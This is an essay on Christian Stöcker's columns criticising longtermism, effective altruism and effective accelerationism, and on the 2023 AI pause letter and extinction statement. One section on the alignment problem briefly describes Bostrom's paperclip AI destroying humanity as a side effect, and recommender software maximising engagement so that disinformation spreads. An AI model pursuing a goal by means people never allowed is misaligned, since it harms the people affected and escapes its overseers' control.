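# Christian Stöcker on AI extinction warnings, longtermism and effective altruism

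## Who Stöcker is and the ideas he writes about

Christian Stöcker (born 1973) is a German cognitive psychologist, journalist and author. He is a professor at the Hamburg University of Applied Sciences (HAW Hamburg) and writes the column "Der Rationalist" ("The Rationalist") for the online edition of the news magazine Der Spiegel. Since 2021 he has criticised longtermism and the technology billionaires who fund it. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Since 2023 he has also written often about artificial intelligence and the fears it raises. He takes some of these fears seriously. In *Welcome to the Age of Artificial Stupidity*, Stöcker (2026) expects the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want to occupy humanity more and more in the coming decades.

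### Career

Stöcker grew up in Würzburg, studied psychology there and in Bristol, and completed a doctorate in cognitive psychology in 2003, according to the profile *Christian Stöcker* by reframetech, a German project on technology and the common good. As a doctoral student he taught seminars on AI and consciousness research, according to *Prof. Dr. Christian Stöcker*, a speaker page from the technology fair DIGITAL X. In 2005 he joined Spiegel Online as a writer and editor for its science and internet desks, and in 2011 he became head of "Netzwelt" ("Net World"), its section for the web, technology and media.

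The biography *Christian Stöcker* from THE NEW INSTITUTE, where he was a fellow, lists a degree in cultural criticism, freelance work for Die Zeit and the Süddeutsche Zeitung, and published research on how people control their behaviour. He has written a weekly column for Spiegel since 2016. At HAW Hamburg he runs the master's programme in digital communication and leads research projects on disinformation and the digital public sphere.

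Stöcker is a psychologist who spent years reporting on technology companies. That background equips him well to judge how ideas about longtermism and AI spread and who funds them. He is not a moral philosopher or a machine-learning researcher, so he has no special authority on the ethics of future generations or on whether engineers can keep control of an advanced AI system. His arguments on those questions have to be judged on their merits.

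Much of his other work deals with how bad people are at grasping exponential change. It is the subject of his book *Das Experiment sind wir* ("We Are the Experiment"), and it shaped a public talk he gave in Dresden on 12 June 2023. TU Dresden's *Rasantes Wachstum, rasanter Wandel* (2023) reports that he showed the audience a series of steep growth curves. The computing power used to train AI had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2019, and the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a neural network, had risen from 1.5 billion in GPT-2 to 175 billion in GPT-3. He also said that AI does not understand meaning and has no consciousness, and that a text generator just looks for the most likely next word. He worried about a flood of convincing disinformation, which AI can produce without understanding it. He did not want to stop AI, but he wanted copyright and personality rights renegotiated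 quickly, and he wanted society to invest in people's ability to recognise fakes before they encounter them, which he called "prebunking".

### The columns

"Der Rationalist" appears on Sundays, according to a podcast page from Universität Hamburg. The name is unrelated to the online rationalist community, a mostly English-speaking circle of bloggers and programmers where worries about human extinction from AI spread early.

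Stöcker was writing about AI years before ChatGPT. His *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Stöcker, 2017) ran under a headline about a god who needs no teachers, and Stöcker (2022) is a column about machines that write poetry. His column on longtermism, *Einflussreiche Philosophie im Silicon Valley*, appeared in 2021. It reached some of the people it was about when Frank R linked to a machine translation on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Frank R's Shortform*. In *Bücher über die Zukunft*, published on New Year's Day 2023, Stöcker reviewed two books about the future, one by the German journalist Ulrike Herrmann and one by the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the best-known advocates of longtermism.

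Three columns on technology and AI followed that spring: *Technologischer Fortschritt* (2023), *Machtkampf der KI* (2023) and *Künstliche Intelligenz* (June 2023). The first appeared within days of an open letter, published in late March by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, that asked for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The second quoted the software developer Simon Willison, as Willison (2023) noted on his blog in *8th May 2023*. The third appeared within days of a one-sentence statement, published at the end of May by the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In July came another column headed *Künstliche Intelligenz* (July 2023), on machines and stolen books.

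*Effective Accelerationism* (2024) is about a newer movement in Silicon Valley whose followers want technology to advance as fast as possible. Stöcker's eight-page piece with the same title appeared in a special issue of Philosophie Magazin in November 2024.

| Date | German title | English translation |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2017 | *Künstliche Intelligenz*: Ein Gott braucht keine Lehrmeister | Artificial intelligence: a god needs no teachers |
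| 7 November 2021 | *Einflussreiche Philosophie im Silicon Valley*: ist Longtermism die Rettung – oder eine Gefahr? | Influential philosophy in Silicon Valley: is longtermism our salvation – or a danger? |
| 17 July 2022 | *Maschine dichtet – Maschine denkt?* | Machine writes poetry – machine thinks? |
| 1 January 2023 | *Bücher über die Zukunft*: zwei spektakuläre Visionen. Beide sind falsch | Books about the future: two spectacular visions. Both are wrong |
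| 1 April 2023 | *Technologischer Fortschritt*: die Rückkehr des Wunderglaubens | Technological progress: the return of belief in miracles |
| 7 May 2023 | *Machtkampf der KI*: es rollt ein Tsunami auf uns zu | The AI power struggle: a tsunami is rolling towards us |
| 4 June 2023 | *Künstliche Intelligenz*: die Angst vor dem Monster hinter der Maske | Artificial intelligence: the fear of the monster behind the mask |
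| 17 July 2023 | *Künstliche Intelligenz*: Maschinen, die geklaute Bücher lesen | Artificial intelligence: machines that read stolen books |
| 7 January 2024 | *Effective Accelerationism*: die neue Silicon-Valley-Ideologie ist dunkel und kalt | Effective accelerationism: the new Silicon Valley ideology is dark and cold |
| 29 November 2024 (Philosophie Magazin) | *Effective Accelerationism*: same title | As above |
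| May 2026 | Original title not known | *Welcome to the Age of Artificial Stupidity* |

Stöcker's weekly column began in 2016 and runs to several hundred pieces, so the columns discussed here are a small part of what he has written. Only the May 2026 column is available here in full, in an English translation. The account of the others relies on quotations, other people's summaries, or entries in HAW Hamburg's repository, which give a title and a date but no text. Headlines are poor evidence of what a column argues, especially because editors often write them.

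### From effective altruism to existential risk

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find where money and work do the most good. For example, the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that about $5,000 spent on bed nets could save one person from dying of malaria. Such estimates are typical of the movement and give donors a reason to switch from less effective charities. The philosopher David Thorstad takes GiveWell's figure as a starting point in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), which he wrote at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute.

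This method can lead to longtermism because it doesn't limit the good to people who are alive now. If a life saved in Malawi counts as much as one saved in Munich, an effective altruist may ask why a life in the year 3000 should count for less. If humanity lasts, future people will vastly outnumber those alive today, so anything that reliably improves their prospects will do more good than almost anything that helps only the present generation.

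It is hard to affect the far future reliably, because most of what people do today will leave no traceable mark on the world in ten thousand years. Extinction would leave one, because it is permanent. This is why longtermists give so much attention to existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation, concludes in *The case for reducing existential risks* that "our first priority should be to survive." The case can look overwhelming when expressed in money. Thorstad cites an estimate by Hilary Greaves and MacAskill that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids cost fourteen cents per life saved in expectation. Bed nets, at $5,000 per life saved, cost about 35,000 times as much.

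People can accept some of these ideas without accepting the rest. Many effective altruists give to malaria charities and don't concern themselves with the far future. People can also care about extinction without being longtermists, since a catastrophe that killed everyone now alive would be bad enough. But the full chain of reasoning appealed to some very rich people. In *An odd and peculiar ideology*, an interview with the longtermism critic Émile Torres for the German outlet netzpolitik.org, Menhard introduces longtermism as the central school of thought of technology magnates such as Elon Musk and the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn. Their support helps explain why Stöcker, a former technology editor, would write a column about moral philosophy.

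### Bostrom's arithmetic

The best-known version of the sum comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he argued that on many theories of value, even a relatively small reduction in existential risk has enormous expected value (the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up). Thorstad sets out the numbers as follows.

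Suppose humanity never leaves Earth, and one billion people live here at any time for another billion years. That makes 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ years of human life. At a hundred years per life, it is 10¹⁶ lives. Now suppose somebody lowers the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point. A percentage point is 10⁻², a millionth is 10⁻⁶, so the reduction is 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million. Then:

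10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives.

In Bostrom's calculation, a reduction in extinction risk too small for anyone to notice has an expected value of a hundred million lives. He considered the inputs conservative because they leave out space colonies and minds running on computers, either of which would make the figure many orders of magnitude larger.

The multiplication is right, but the result depends on assumptions, some of them moral. In the calculation, a future life is worth as much as a present one, and creating an extra happy person is the same kind of gain as saving someone. Philosophers who hold that creating happy people is morally neutral will discard most of the 10¹⁶ lives. The calculation also assumes that a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of securing 10¹⁶ lives is exactly as good as saving 10⁸ people for certain. Anyone who took that gamble would almost certainly achieve nothing,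 and a person who is averse to risk, or who distrusts tiny probabilities of huge benefits, can reject the equation.

Thorstad accepts all of this for the sake of argument and disputes the factual assumptions. He argues that a population of one billion for a billion years is not a conservative estimate, because humanity will probably die out far sooner and standard demographic models give a significant chance of a population well below a billion. His main objection is about what the 10⁻⁸ refers to. It has to be an absolute reduction, subtracted from the risk itself rather than a fraction of it, and it has to apply to *cumulative* risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at any point in the billion years. But people today can mostly influence only the risk in their own century and perhaps the next few.

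If the risk per century is *r*, the chance of surviving ten million centuries is (1 − *r*)^10,000,000. For that chance to reach even 10⁻⁸, *r* must fall to between one and two in a million. Many longtermists put the risk for this century at fifteen to twenty percent, around a hundred thousand times higher. A seemingly tiny increase in the chance of long-term survival may therefore require a huge drop in the danger humanity faces every century, for longer than anyone alive can influence.

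With Bostrom's own numbers, the value of reducing extinction risk this century depends heavily on the risk in later centuries. If his billion people face a 20 percent risk of extinction in every century, getting through this one gains, on average, only about five centuries of human life, counting this one. By the kind of formula Thorstad uses, cutting the risk in this century alone by 10⁻⁸ is then worth about 50 lives. With a constant risk of 1 percent per century, it is worth about 1,000. It is worth the hundred million lives only if the risk drops to practically zero after this century and stays there for the remaining billion years.

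Fifty lives are well worth saving, and at GiveWell's price, saving as many with bed nets would cost $250,000. But fifty lives do not outweigh every other claim on a donor's money, and the original calculation was persuasive because its result did. Longtermists can answer with what Thorstad calls the Time of Perils Hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level, making this century special. That may be true, but it is a substantial prediction about the next billion years, and the figure of a hundred million lives depends on it. Awkwardly for longtermists, a high risk in every century makes work on preventing extinction less valuable, even though it sounds like a reason to put that work first.

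### The alignment problem

The alignment problem is how to get an AI system to pursue what people want by means they accept. The system may misunderstand the goal, or it may understand the goal but reach it in a way nobody would have allowed. Stöcker defines the problem in much the same terms in his 2026 column and illustrates it with Bostrom's thought experiment, in which an AI told to make paperclips covers the planet with paperclip factories and wipes out humanity as a side effect.

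The thought experiment uses an extreme case to link the alignment problem to existential risk, and it is one reason longtermists care about AI. But a misaligned system can also do modest, ordinary damage, and the worry is much older than longtermism. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about giving a purpose to a machine too fast to interrupt. Harm to people alive today also matters without Bostrom's calculation about the 10¹⁶ people who might live later.

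## His case against longtermism and effective altruism

Stöcker set out his objections to longtermism in his column of 7 November 2021. According to a reader's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, he explained some of the movement's main ideas and agreed that short-term thinking is a big problem in society. He then objected that longtermists neglect climate change, citing an essay in the online magazine Aeon by the philosopher Émile Torres, who published at the time as Phil Torres.

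Longtermists also start by criticising short-term thinking. In *Was wir der Zukunft schulden*, the German edition of *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill (2022) points out that future people cannot vote, lobby or bargain, so politicians have no incentive to consider them. He gives burning fossil fuels as one example of an act with very long-lasting consequences, because natural processes will need hundreds of thousands of years to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level. Stöcker and MacAskill both want societies to look much further ahead, but they disagree about which dangers deserve attention, and Stöcker also distrusts the people who fund longtermist work.

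### Torres's critique

Torres was once a longtermist and published a book in 2017 defending the general idea. By October 2021, Torres saw it as "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today". The MetaFilter post *mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life* (2021) quotes this line from the Aeon essay, along with Torres's complaint that hardly anyone outside elite universities and Silicon Valley had heard of such an influential ideology. *Qu'est-ce que l'altruisme efficace ?* (Puel, 2026) still introduces effective altruism to French readers as the most influential and least known philosophy of the AI revolution.

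The numbers in arguments like Bostrom's are so large that any disaster that leaves enough survivors to rebuild looks small beside them. Torres worries that a believer might therefore justify terrible acts to prevent extinction. The theologian Julian Müller, in *KI wird uns alle umbringen!* ("AI will kill us all!"), quotes Torres's illustration with approval. In it, a climate catastrophe that killed three-quarters of humanity would matter, from a cosmic perspective, about as much as a toe that a ninety-year-old stubbed at the age of two.

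The MetaFilter post takes its title from Bostrom, who wrote in 2002 that even the worst wars and epidemics were mere ripples from the perspective of humankind as a whole. In the same sentence he called them tragic for the people immediately affected. He was comparing their scale, which doesn't commit him to indifference to the deaths. The toe comparison also assumes a full recovery, which longtermists don't take for granted. MacAskill devotes a chapter to the collapse of civilisation, since a collapse that humanity never recovered from could destroy almost as much of the future as extinction would.

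Torres has since criticized a wider group of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, for which Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative. The doubt is reasonable, because the label covers both people who want to stop AI development and people who want to speed it up. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, now calls effective altruism a dangerous cult. Stöcker's column came before both the acronym and Torres's use of the word "cult", so neither is evidence of what Stöcker thought in 2021.

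### Climate change

Stöcker has long been concerned about climate change. His book *Männer, die die Welt verbrennen* (2024) ("Men Who Burn the World") is about the ultra-rich and the companies that profit from fossil fuels, and the disinformation they have used to sow doubt for decades. The publisher's description doesn't mention longtermism, but it suggests why he would judge a philosophy about the future by what its followers do about climate change.

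Müller develops the climate objection further. He argues that longtermist writers warn mainly about a superintelligent AI because it could wipe out everyone, whereas climate change would "merely" kill millions or billions of people and destroy ecosystems, which is not enough to count as an existential risk. He adds that scientists are largely certain about the climate and its consequences, but that there is no comparable certainty about AI.

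Longtermists do consider climate change. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at about one in a thousand, compared with about one in ten for unaligned AI. Ord looked for ways warming could make the whole planet uninhabitable, such as a runaway greenhouse effect. He judged them very unlikely, though he couldn't rule them out. He also said climate change could make other catastrophes more likely, such as a war between great powers.

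MacAskill also writes at length about the climate. On the path he considers most likely, the sea rises by about three-quarters of a metre by 2100 and by ten to twenty metres within a thousand years. The later rise would put most of Hanoi, Shanghai, Kolkata, Tokyo and New York under water. He thinks the health benefits alone justify a rapid exit from fossil fuels, and he treats clean energy as the benchmark other longtermist projects have to meet. But he thinks handling AI wisely, preventing pandemics and avoiding technological stagnation are at least as important, and that people often overlook them.

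A fairer version of Stöcker's objection is that longtermists rank climate change too low. Ranking dangers by existential risk leaves out most of the harm that fossil fuels do to living people, as a rough calculation shows. If an existential climate catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, Ord's odds of one in a thousand imply eight million expected deaths over a century. By MacAskill's figures, air pollution from fossil fuels kills 3.6 million people a year, or eight million in a little over two years.

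Longtermists can reply that governments and companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on clean energy, so an extra euro may do more good elsewhere. That is a sensible argument about where to give, but it doesn't mean climate change is a small problem.

Müller's point about evidence is weaker than it looks, since poor evidence about AI could mean that one in ten is either too high or too low. But it is a reason to distrust the hundredfold gap between Ord's two estimates, because the lower one is based on decades of climate physics and the higher one mostly on informed opinion.

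### The excuse argument

In the passage of the column that Müller quotes, Stöcker asked whether the ultra-rich people who finance longtermism like it above all because it seems to be "a good excuse" for not dealing with the suffering and existential dangers of the present. It would let them turn to their own hobbies instead, on the grounds that humanity's potential was at stake. He posed this as a question and did not assert it.

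Stöcker's argument depends on three claims: that longtermism ranks relieving present suffering below tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, that its rich funders benefit from this ranking, and that this benefit explains why the idea appeals to them.

Some longtermists do rank present suffering that low. Bostrom's arithmetic implies such a ranking, and Greaves and MacAskill wrote in a 2019 working paper that people evaluating actions can often begin by ignoring everything that happens in the first hundred or even thousand years. They dropped the sentence from a later version. Müller cites a 2013 dissertation by the philosopher Nick Beckstead, which he reads as a case for letting a child from the global South drown. Beckstead made the narrower but still startling claim that saving a life in a rich country was probably more important than saving one in a poor country, *other things being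 equal*, because people in rich countries produce and innovate more. Other things are seldom equal, since a donor can save a life in a poor country for far less money. Even so, it is a strange claim for a movement that began by insisting that distance doesn't matter.

MacAskill defends a milder view in his book. He accepts giving people alive today extra weight, both because they include our families, friends and fellow citizens and because we owe something to those who benefit us. He asks only that future people get noticeable weight. Somebody could agree with that and still give most of their donations to malaria charities. The German translation gives a slightly different impression, calling influencing the future "die oberste moralische Priorität" (the highest moral priority) where the English has "a key moral priority". Whether the premise of the excuse argument is true depends on which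 of these views a funder holds.

The claim that funders gain is harder to assess. Torres had raised a similar suspicion four months before Stöcker, in Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021). Torres wrote that a cynical reader might think Jaan Tallinn, with an estimated $900 million, was playing down a threat that would probably never hurt him. Torres also listed refuges of the very rich, including Peter Thiel's retreat in New Zealand, and repeated an estimate by the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had bought some kind of "apocalypse insurance", such as a bunker. Stöcker (2022) took up that subject the following May in *Apokalypse-Immobilien* ("Apocalypse real estate"), under a headline about the stupidity of the rich.

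Bunkers show that some rich people expect to escape a disaster, but not that longtermism benefits them. A billionaire can ignore malaria for free, so giving millions to a research institute is an expensive excuse. The word "hobbies" fits some funders better than others. Elon Musk, whom Müller describes as a patron of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, also owns a rocket company and wants to settle space, and a philosophy that values humanity's expansion into space makes that ambition look good. Donors may also gain a good reputation, but they could get that by funding bed nets too.

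In *Against Jackpot-Longtermism*, Karpf does not object to longtermism as a philosophical thought experiment, but asks who is promoting it as a social movement and why. If it served mainly as an excuse to ignore present suffering, its funders should lose interest in that suffering once they adopt it. The record is mixed. GiveWell directed several hundred million dollars a year to health programmes in poor countries in the first half of the 2020s, and much of that money came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who are also among the biggest funders of work on AI risk. Funding that work evidently did not lead them to ignore diseases such as malaria.

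On the other side, Müller sees a shift within the movement from extreme poverty towards existential risk. Jacob Davis argues in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. If he is right, the movement has a self-dealing problem, which is different from indifference to the poor but could leave the same people without help.

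Stöcker's question about the funders' motives proves very little against longtermism, because even a funder with the worst motives may be paying for a true idea. The strength of Thorstad's objections to Bostrom's arithmetic, for example, doesn't depend on who funded it. But the question is a good reason to look closely at who is paying. Motives matter more when outsiders have to decide how far to trust a field that depends on a few donors, or how much influence those donors should have over public priorities.

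### Two books about the future

The two books Stöcker reviewed on New Year's Day 2023 were very likely MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* and Ulrike Herrmann's *Das Ende des Kapitalismus* ("The End of Capitalism"), both published in 2022. According to the critical essay *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, MacAskill's book had been a heavily publicized bestseller, with a New Yorker profile, an appearance on The Daily Show and an endorsement from Musk.

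Herrmann and MacAskill want nearly opposite things. Herrmann argues that capitalism needs growth and that green energy will never be plentiful enough to sustain that growth, so rich countries must shrink their economies in an orderly way. Her model is Britain's war economy after 1940, in which businesses stayed private while the state planned production and rationed goods. MacAskill fears stagnation and wants cheap clean energy to raise living standards in poor countries.

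He accepts that growth must end at some point. If the world economy grew by 2 percent a year for another 10,000 years, it would be 10⁸⁶ times its present size. There are fewer than 10⁶⁷ atoms within 10,000 light years of Earth, so each would have to yield about 10¹⁹ times what the whole world produces today. Herrmann and MacAskill disagree by several thousand years about when growth must end.

The review's headline calls both visions wrong, but the books have so little in common that a reader cannot infer Stöcker's reasons from the headline.

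MacAskill has an answer to the 2021 complaint because he used to make it himself. As a student he had worked at a rehabilitation centre for polio victims in Ethiopia. When a colleague first explained longtermism to him, he thought there were enough real problems for real people, and that speculating about the far future was a distraction, like science fiction. He says he changed his mind as he learned more about the technologies that might soon arrive and came to think people could do something about them.

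MacAskill concedes that the long-term effects of a decision can be very hard to foresee, but he offers cases where people managed to produce such effects. In 1790 Benjamin Franklin set aside $1,000 each for Boston and Philadelphia, to be paid out partly after 100 years and partly after 200. In 1990 Boston received almost $5 million and Philadelphia $2.3 million. But this example covers only two centuries, a tiny part of the million years MacAskill uses to illustrate how long humanity might last, and it comes from a country whose courts and banks kept working. Historians also write little about the bequests that came to nothing.

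*The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, a review in The New Republic, stresses the sacrifices that longtermism demands of people today. MacAskill would reply with the example of decarbonisation, which helps people now and later. That reply works when the interests of present and future people coincide. His book is less reassuring about cases where they conflict, which are the cases Stöcker asked about.

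### The collapse of FTX

Seven weeks before the review appeared, effective altruism lost its most famous donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The company was worth $32 billion at the start of November 2022. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, owing about $8 billion to possibly a million creditors, according to MercatorNet's *Will the 'effective altruism' movement go up in smoke along with FTX?*. Customers' money had gone to Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. A New York jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023, and he received a 25-year sentence the following March.

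Bankman-Fried had close ties to the movement. He was a student in 2012 when MacAskill introduced him over lunch to "earning to give", the idea that some people do the most good by taking a highly paid job and donating much of the income. A decade later, his FTX Future Fund was paying for longtermist projects, with MacAskill as an adviser.

MacAskill condemned the misuse of customers' money, if that was what had happened, and recognised that association with his ideas had earned FTX goodwill. "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed," he wrote, in a statement that Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022) reproduces. Some members of the movement blamed an immature culture that had let a young founder do without proper financial oversight, rather than longtermism itself. The movement continued, and Levov's *Getting Good* (2026) begins at one of its conferences, held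 near Times Square in October 2025. Davis reports that Manifund, which raises money for effective altruist causes, has since hired Caroline Ellison, Alameda's former chief executive, who was also convicted of fraud, despite considerable protest.

FTX gives the excuse argument some support. When a journalist asked whether his talk of ethics was "mostly a front", Bankman-Fried said yes, though he added that this wasn't all of it. If so, he used philanthropy to win trust. But Torres (2022), in *What the Sam Bankman-Fried debacle can teach us about “longtermism”*, blamed the philosophy itself for the fraud, which makes more sense if Bankman-Fried believed in it and thought that the good he could do with the money justified the risk. If the ideas were only a front, they can't also have motivated the fraud. Project Syndicate's *Faking It, Making It, Losing It* gives a plainer explanation, attributing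 the rise and fall of FTX to marketing, trickery and speculation. It likens FTX to the Mississippi Company bubble of the eighteenth century, which arose without any such philosophy.

There is no evidence that Stöcker wrote about FTX. The date of his review alone does not show that he did.

### Effective accelerationism

Stöcker also criticizes the Silicon Valley philosophy of people who want AI built faster. In January 2024 he wrote about effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", which the headline described as "dark and cold". The name is a play on effective altruism. Its followers believe that slowing down technology, especially AI, does harm.

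In May 2022 a Twitter user who called himself Beff Jezos announced the movement as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Forbes later identified him as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. In the movement's founding texts, he and his allies drew on thermodynamics to argue that the universe favours forms of life that are better at capturing and using energy, that more intelligent civilisations do this best, and that people should help the process along. They felt no special loyalty to biological life. Their argument is weak even if the physics is right, because a tendency in nature gives nobody a reason to promote it.

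The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave the movement money and fame. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* sums up its message as "accelerate or die" and notes that followers dismiss their critics as "decels" and "doomers". In a manifesto of October 2023, Andreessen wrote that it is a form of murder if people die because somebody prevented an AI that could have saved them. An article by the German broadcaster n-tv, *Hinter den Gefahren einer Superintelligenz steckt eine totalitäre Ideologie* (2026), partly attributes the AI companies' resistance to regulation to some billionaires' belief in unconditional progress.

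Accelerationists and longtermists oppose each other on AI risk. Andreessen put "existential risk" on a list of hostile ideas, alongside "sustainability". Some critics see little underlying difference between the two camps. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, Molly White calls both effective altruism and effective accelerationism a thin philosophical veneer on the technology industry's usual impulses.

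In the abstract of his November 2024 article for Philosophie Magazin, Stöcker contrasts attempts to use technology for the good of humanity with a newer worldview that relies on acceleration, unleashing and struggle. The article's keywords include futurism and fascism, probably because Andreessen's manifesto paraphrases the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti. Marinetti founded Futurism in 1909 with a text praising speed, machines and war, and helped write the first manifesto of Italian Fascism ten years later.

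## Extinction warnings, the alignment problem and present harms

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published the pause letter, which called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. It proposed that the laboratories and independent experts use the time to write shared safety rules, and that governments step in if the laboratories refused. More than 1,100 people immediately signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most respected AI researchers, also signed. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose laboratories would have had to do much of the pausing, did not sign,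 and no laboratory paused.

The extinction statement followed on 30 May. In a single sentence, the Center for AI Safety called for the risk of human extinction from AI to be treated as "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that more than 350 people had signed, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's systems. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, according to the technology site Slashdot, so the list now included the heads of all three leading companies. Bengio signed again. Fortune (2023) reported that the organisers wanted to "open up discussion", and the statement proposed no law, deadline or obligation.

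The leading companies would have lost money and possibly their lead in a pause, whereas the extinction statement committed them to nothing. Altman's signature is therefore weak evidence that he would give anything up for safety. Hinton's is stronger evidence, because he had recently resigned from Google to draw attention to the dangers, as AppleInsider reported in *AI could lead humanity to extinction if not controlled, claims experts*.

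### Stöcker in 2023

On 19 March 2023, days before the pause letter, Stöcker published a column titled *Künstliche Intelligenz: warum wir schleunigst Robotergesetze brauchen* ("Artificial intelligence: why we urgently need robot laws"). The columns of 1 April, 7 May and 4 June followed. Given their timing, these three may have been replies to the two appeals, but their dates and headlines don't show what he thought of the signatories.

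The June headline, about the fear of a monster behind a mask, is a good example. The monster is probably the shoggoth, a shapeless creature from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction. AI researchers were sharing a joke that spring in which a language model is a shoggoth wearing a smiley mask. The mask is the friendly chatbot, and nobody really understands what is behind it. A columnist could use that image to express the fear, explain it or mock it.

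Eight days after the June column, he gave the Dresden talk on AI and the public sphere. TU Dresden's account of the evening does not mention extinction. His alarming examples were false reports that the Pentagon was burning, which can make share prices fall sharply, and that Joe Biden had died. He also expected AI to make some jobs obsolete and new medical treatments possible. He would rather prepare the public than stop AI, which puts him at some distance from the pause letter, although its signatories were asking only for a delay.

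Stöcker explained the mechanism behind his worry in a chapter of the conference volume *KI Text. Diskurse über KI Textgeneratoren* (2024). Search engines and social networks use recommender systems, software that chooses what each user sees next. Facebook tunes this software mainly to increase "engagement", which combines reactions, shares and comments, while YouTube tunes it mainly to increase the time people spend watching. People react more to emotional posts, especially negative ones, so the software spreads those posts further. It does not take accuracy into account, which gives liars an advantage over reporters because liars can make a story as infuriating as they like.

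Stöcker cites a 2018 study in Science by Soroush Vosoughi and colleagues, which found that false news spread farther and faster than true news on Twitter. In simulations he ran with the computer scientist Mike Preuss, a recommender like YouTube's inevitably suggested some unsuitable videos, and its mistakes tended to increase the longer a viewer kept watching. Text and image generators now supply such systems with endless cheap material. Stöcker says it often remains unclear how much disinformation affects decisions such as voting. He says the evidence is better for vaccination, because parents who believe that vaccines cause autism vaccinate their children less often.

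This is already a modest alignment problem. The companies set their software to maximise engagement, it did so, and by Stöcker's account they accidentally created an excellent environment for disinformation. Russell made much the same argument about social media in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and also signed both appeals, which shows that a person can worry about both recommender systems and extinction.

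### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Many critics of the appeals disagreed, arguing that talk of AI extinction distracts from the harms AI does now. Émile Torres told Popular Science that the pause letter failed to address social justice and the harm that companies like OpenAI had already done, such as the very low wages of Kenyan contractors who read disturbing texts to make ChatGPT safer. The linguist Emily Bender objected that nobody was building a "digital mind" and worried instead about concentrated power, reproduced oppression, a polluted information ecosystem and wasted energy. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype* reports that critics repeated the charge after the extinction statement and added stolen data to the list of harms.

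Torres was right about the Kenyan workers, but the pause letter did mention some present harms. Its signatories first asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda and automate away all the jobs, and then raised the loss of control over civilisation.

*Forget the “killing machine”* (2026), a blog post from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, makes a German version of the claim. It criticises a Spiegel cover story, by journalists other than Stöcker, that compared AI with the atomic bomb. The post argues that such images distract readers from automated decisions about credit and online content, and from the negotiations over autonomous weapons that states have held at the United Nations since 2014.

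There is no good evidence that Stöcker has made the distraction claim about AI. His 2021 excuse argument resembles it, because both are about neglecting the present for the sake of the future. But he was asking why rich people like longtermism, and he did so a year and a half before the extinction statement was published.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which PNAS published in 2025. They registered their plans in advance and ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. The researchers then measured how worried participants were about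 various risks.

Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. If reading about extinction made people less worried about immediate harms, an experiment of this size should have had a good chance of detecting it.

This is strong evidence against the claim as it applies to individual readers, but much weaker evidence about politics or the media. A person can be very worried about two things at once, but parliamentary committees have limited time and newspapers have limited space. Hoes and Gilardi chose the headlines, so their experiments could not show whether newspapers print fewer stories about biased software when they print more about extinction. A short survey also could not measure the effect of years of such coverage.

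European legislation is a rough test of whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in her annual address to the European Parliament. That December, negotiators agreed on the AI Act, which requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. It also sets rules for AI in hiring and credit scoring. Nobody knows what the law would have looked like without the warnings, but it still covers everyday harms.

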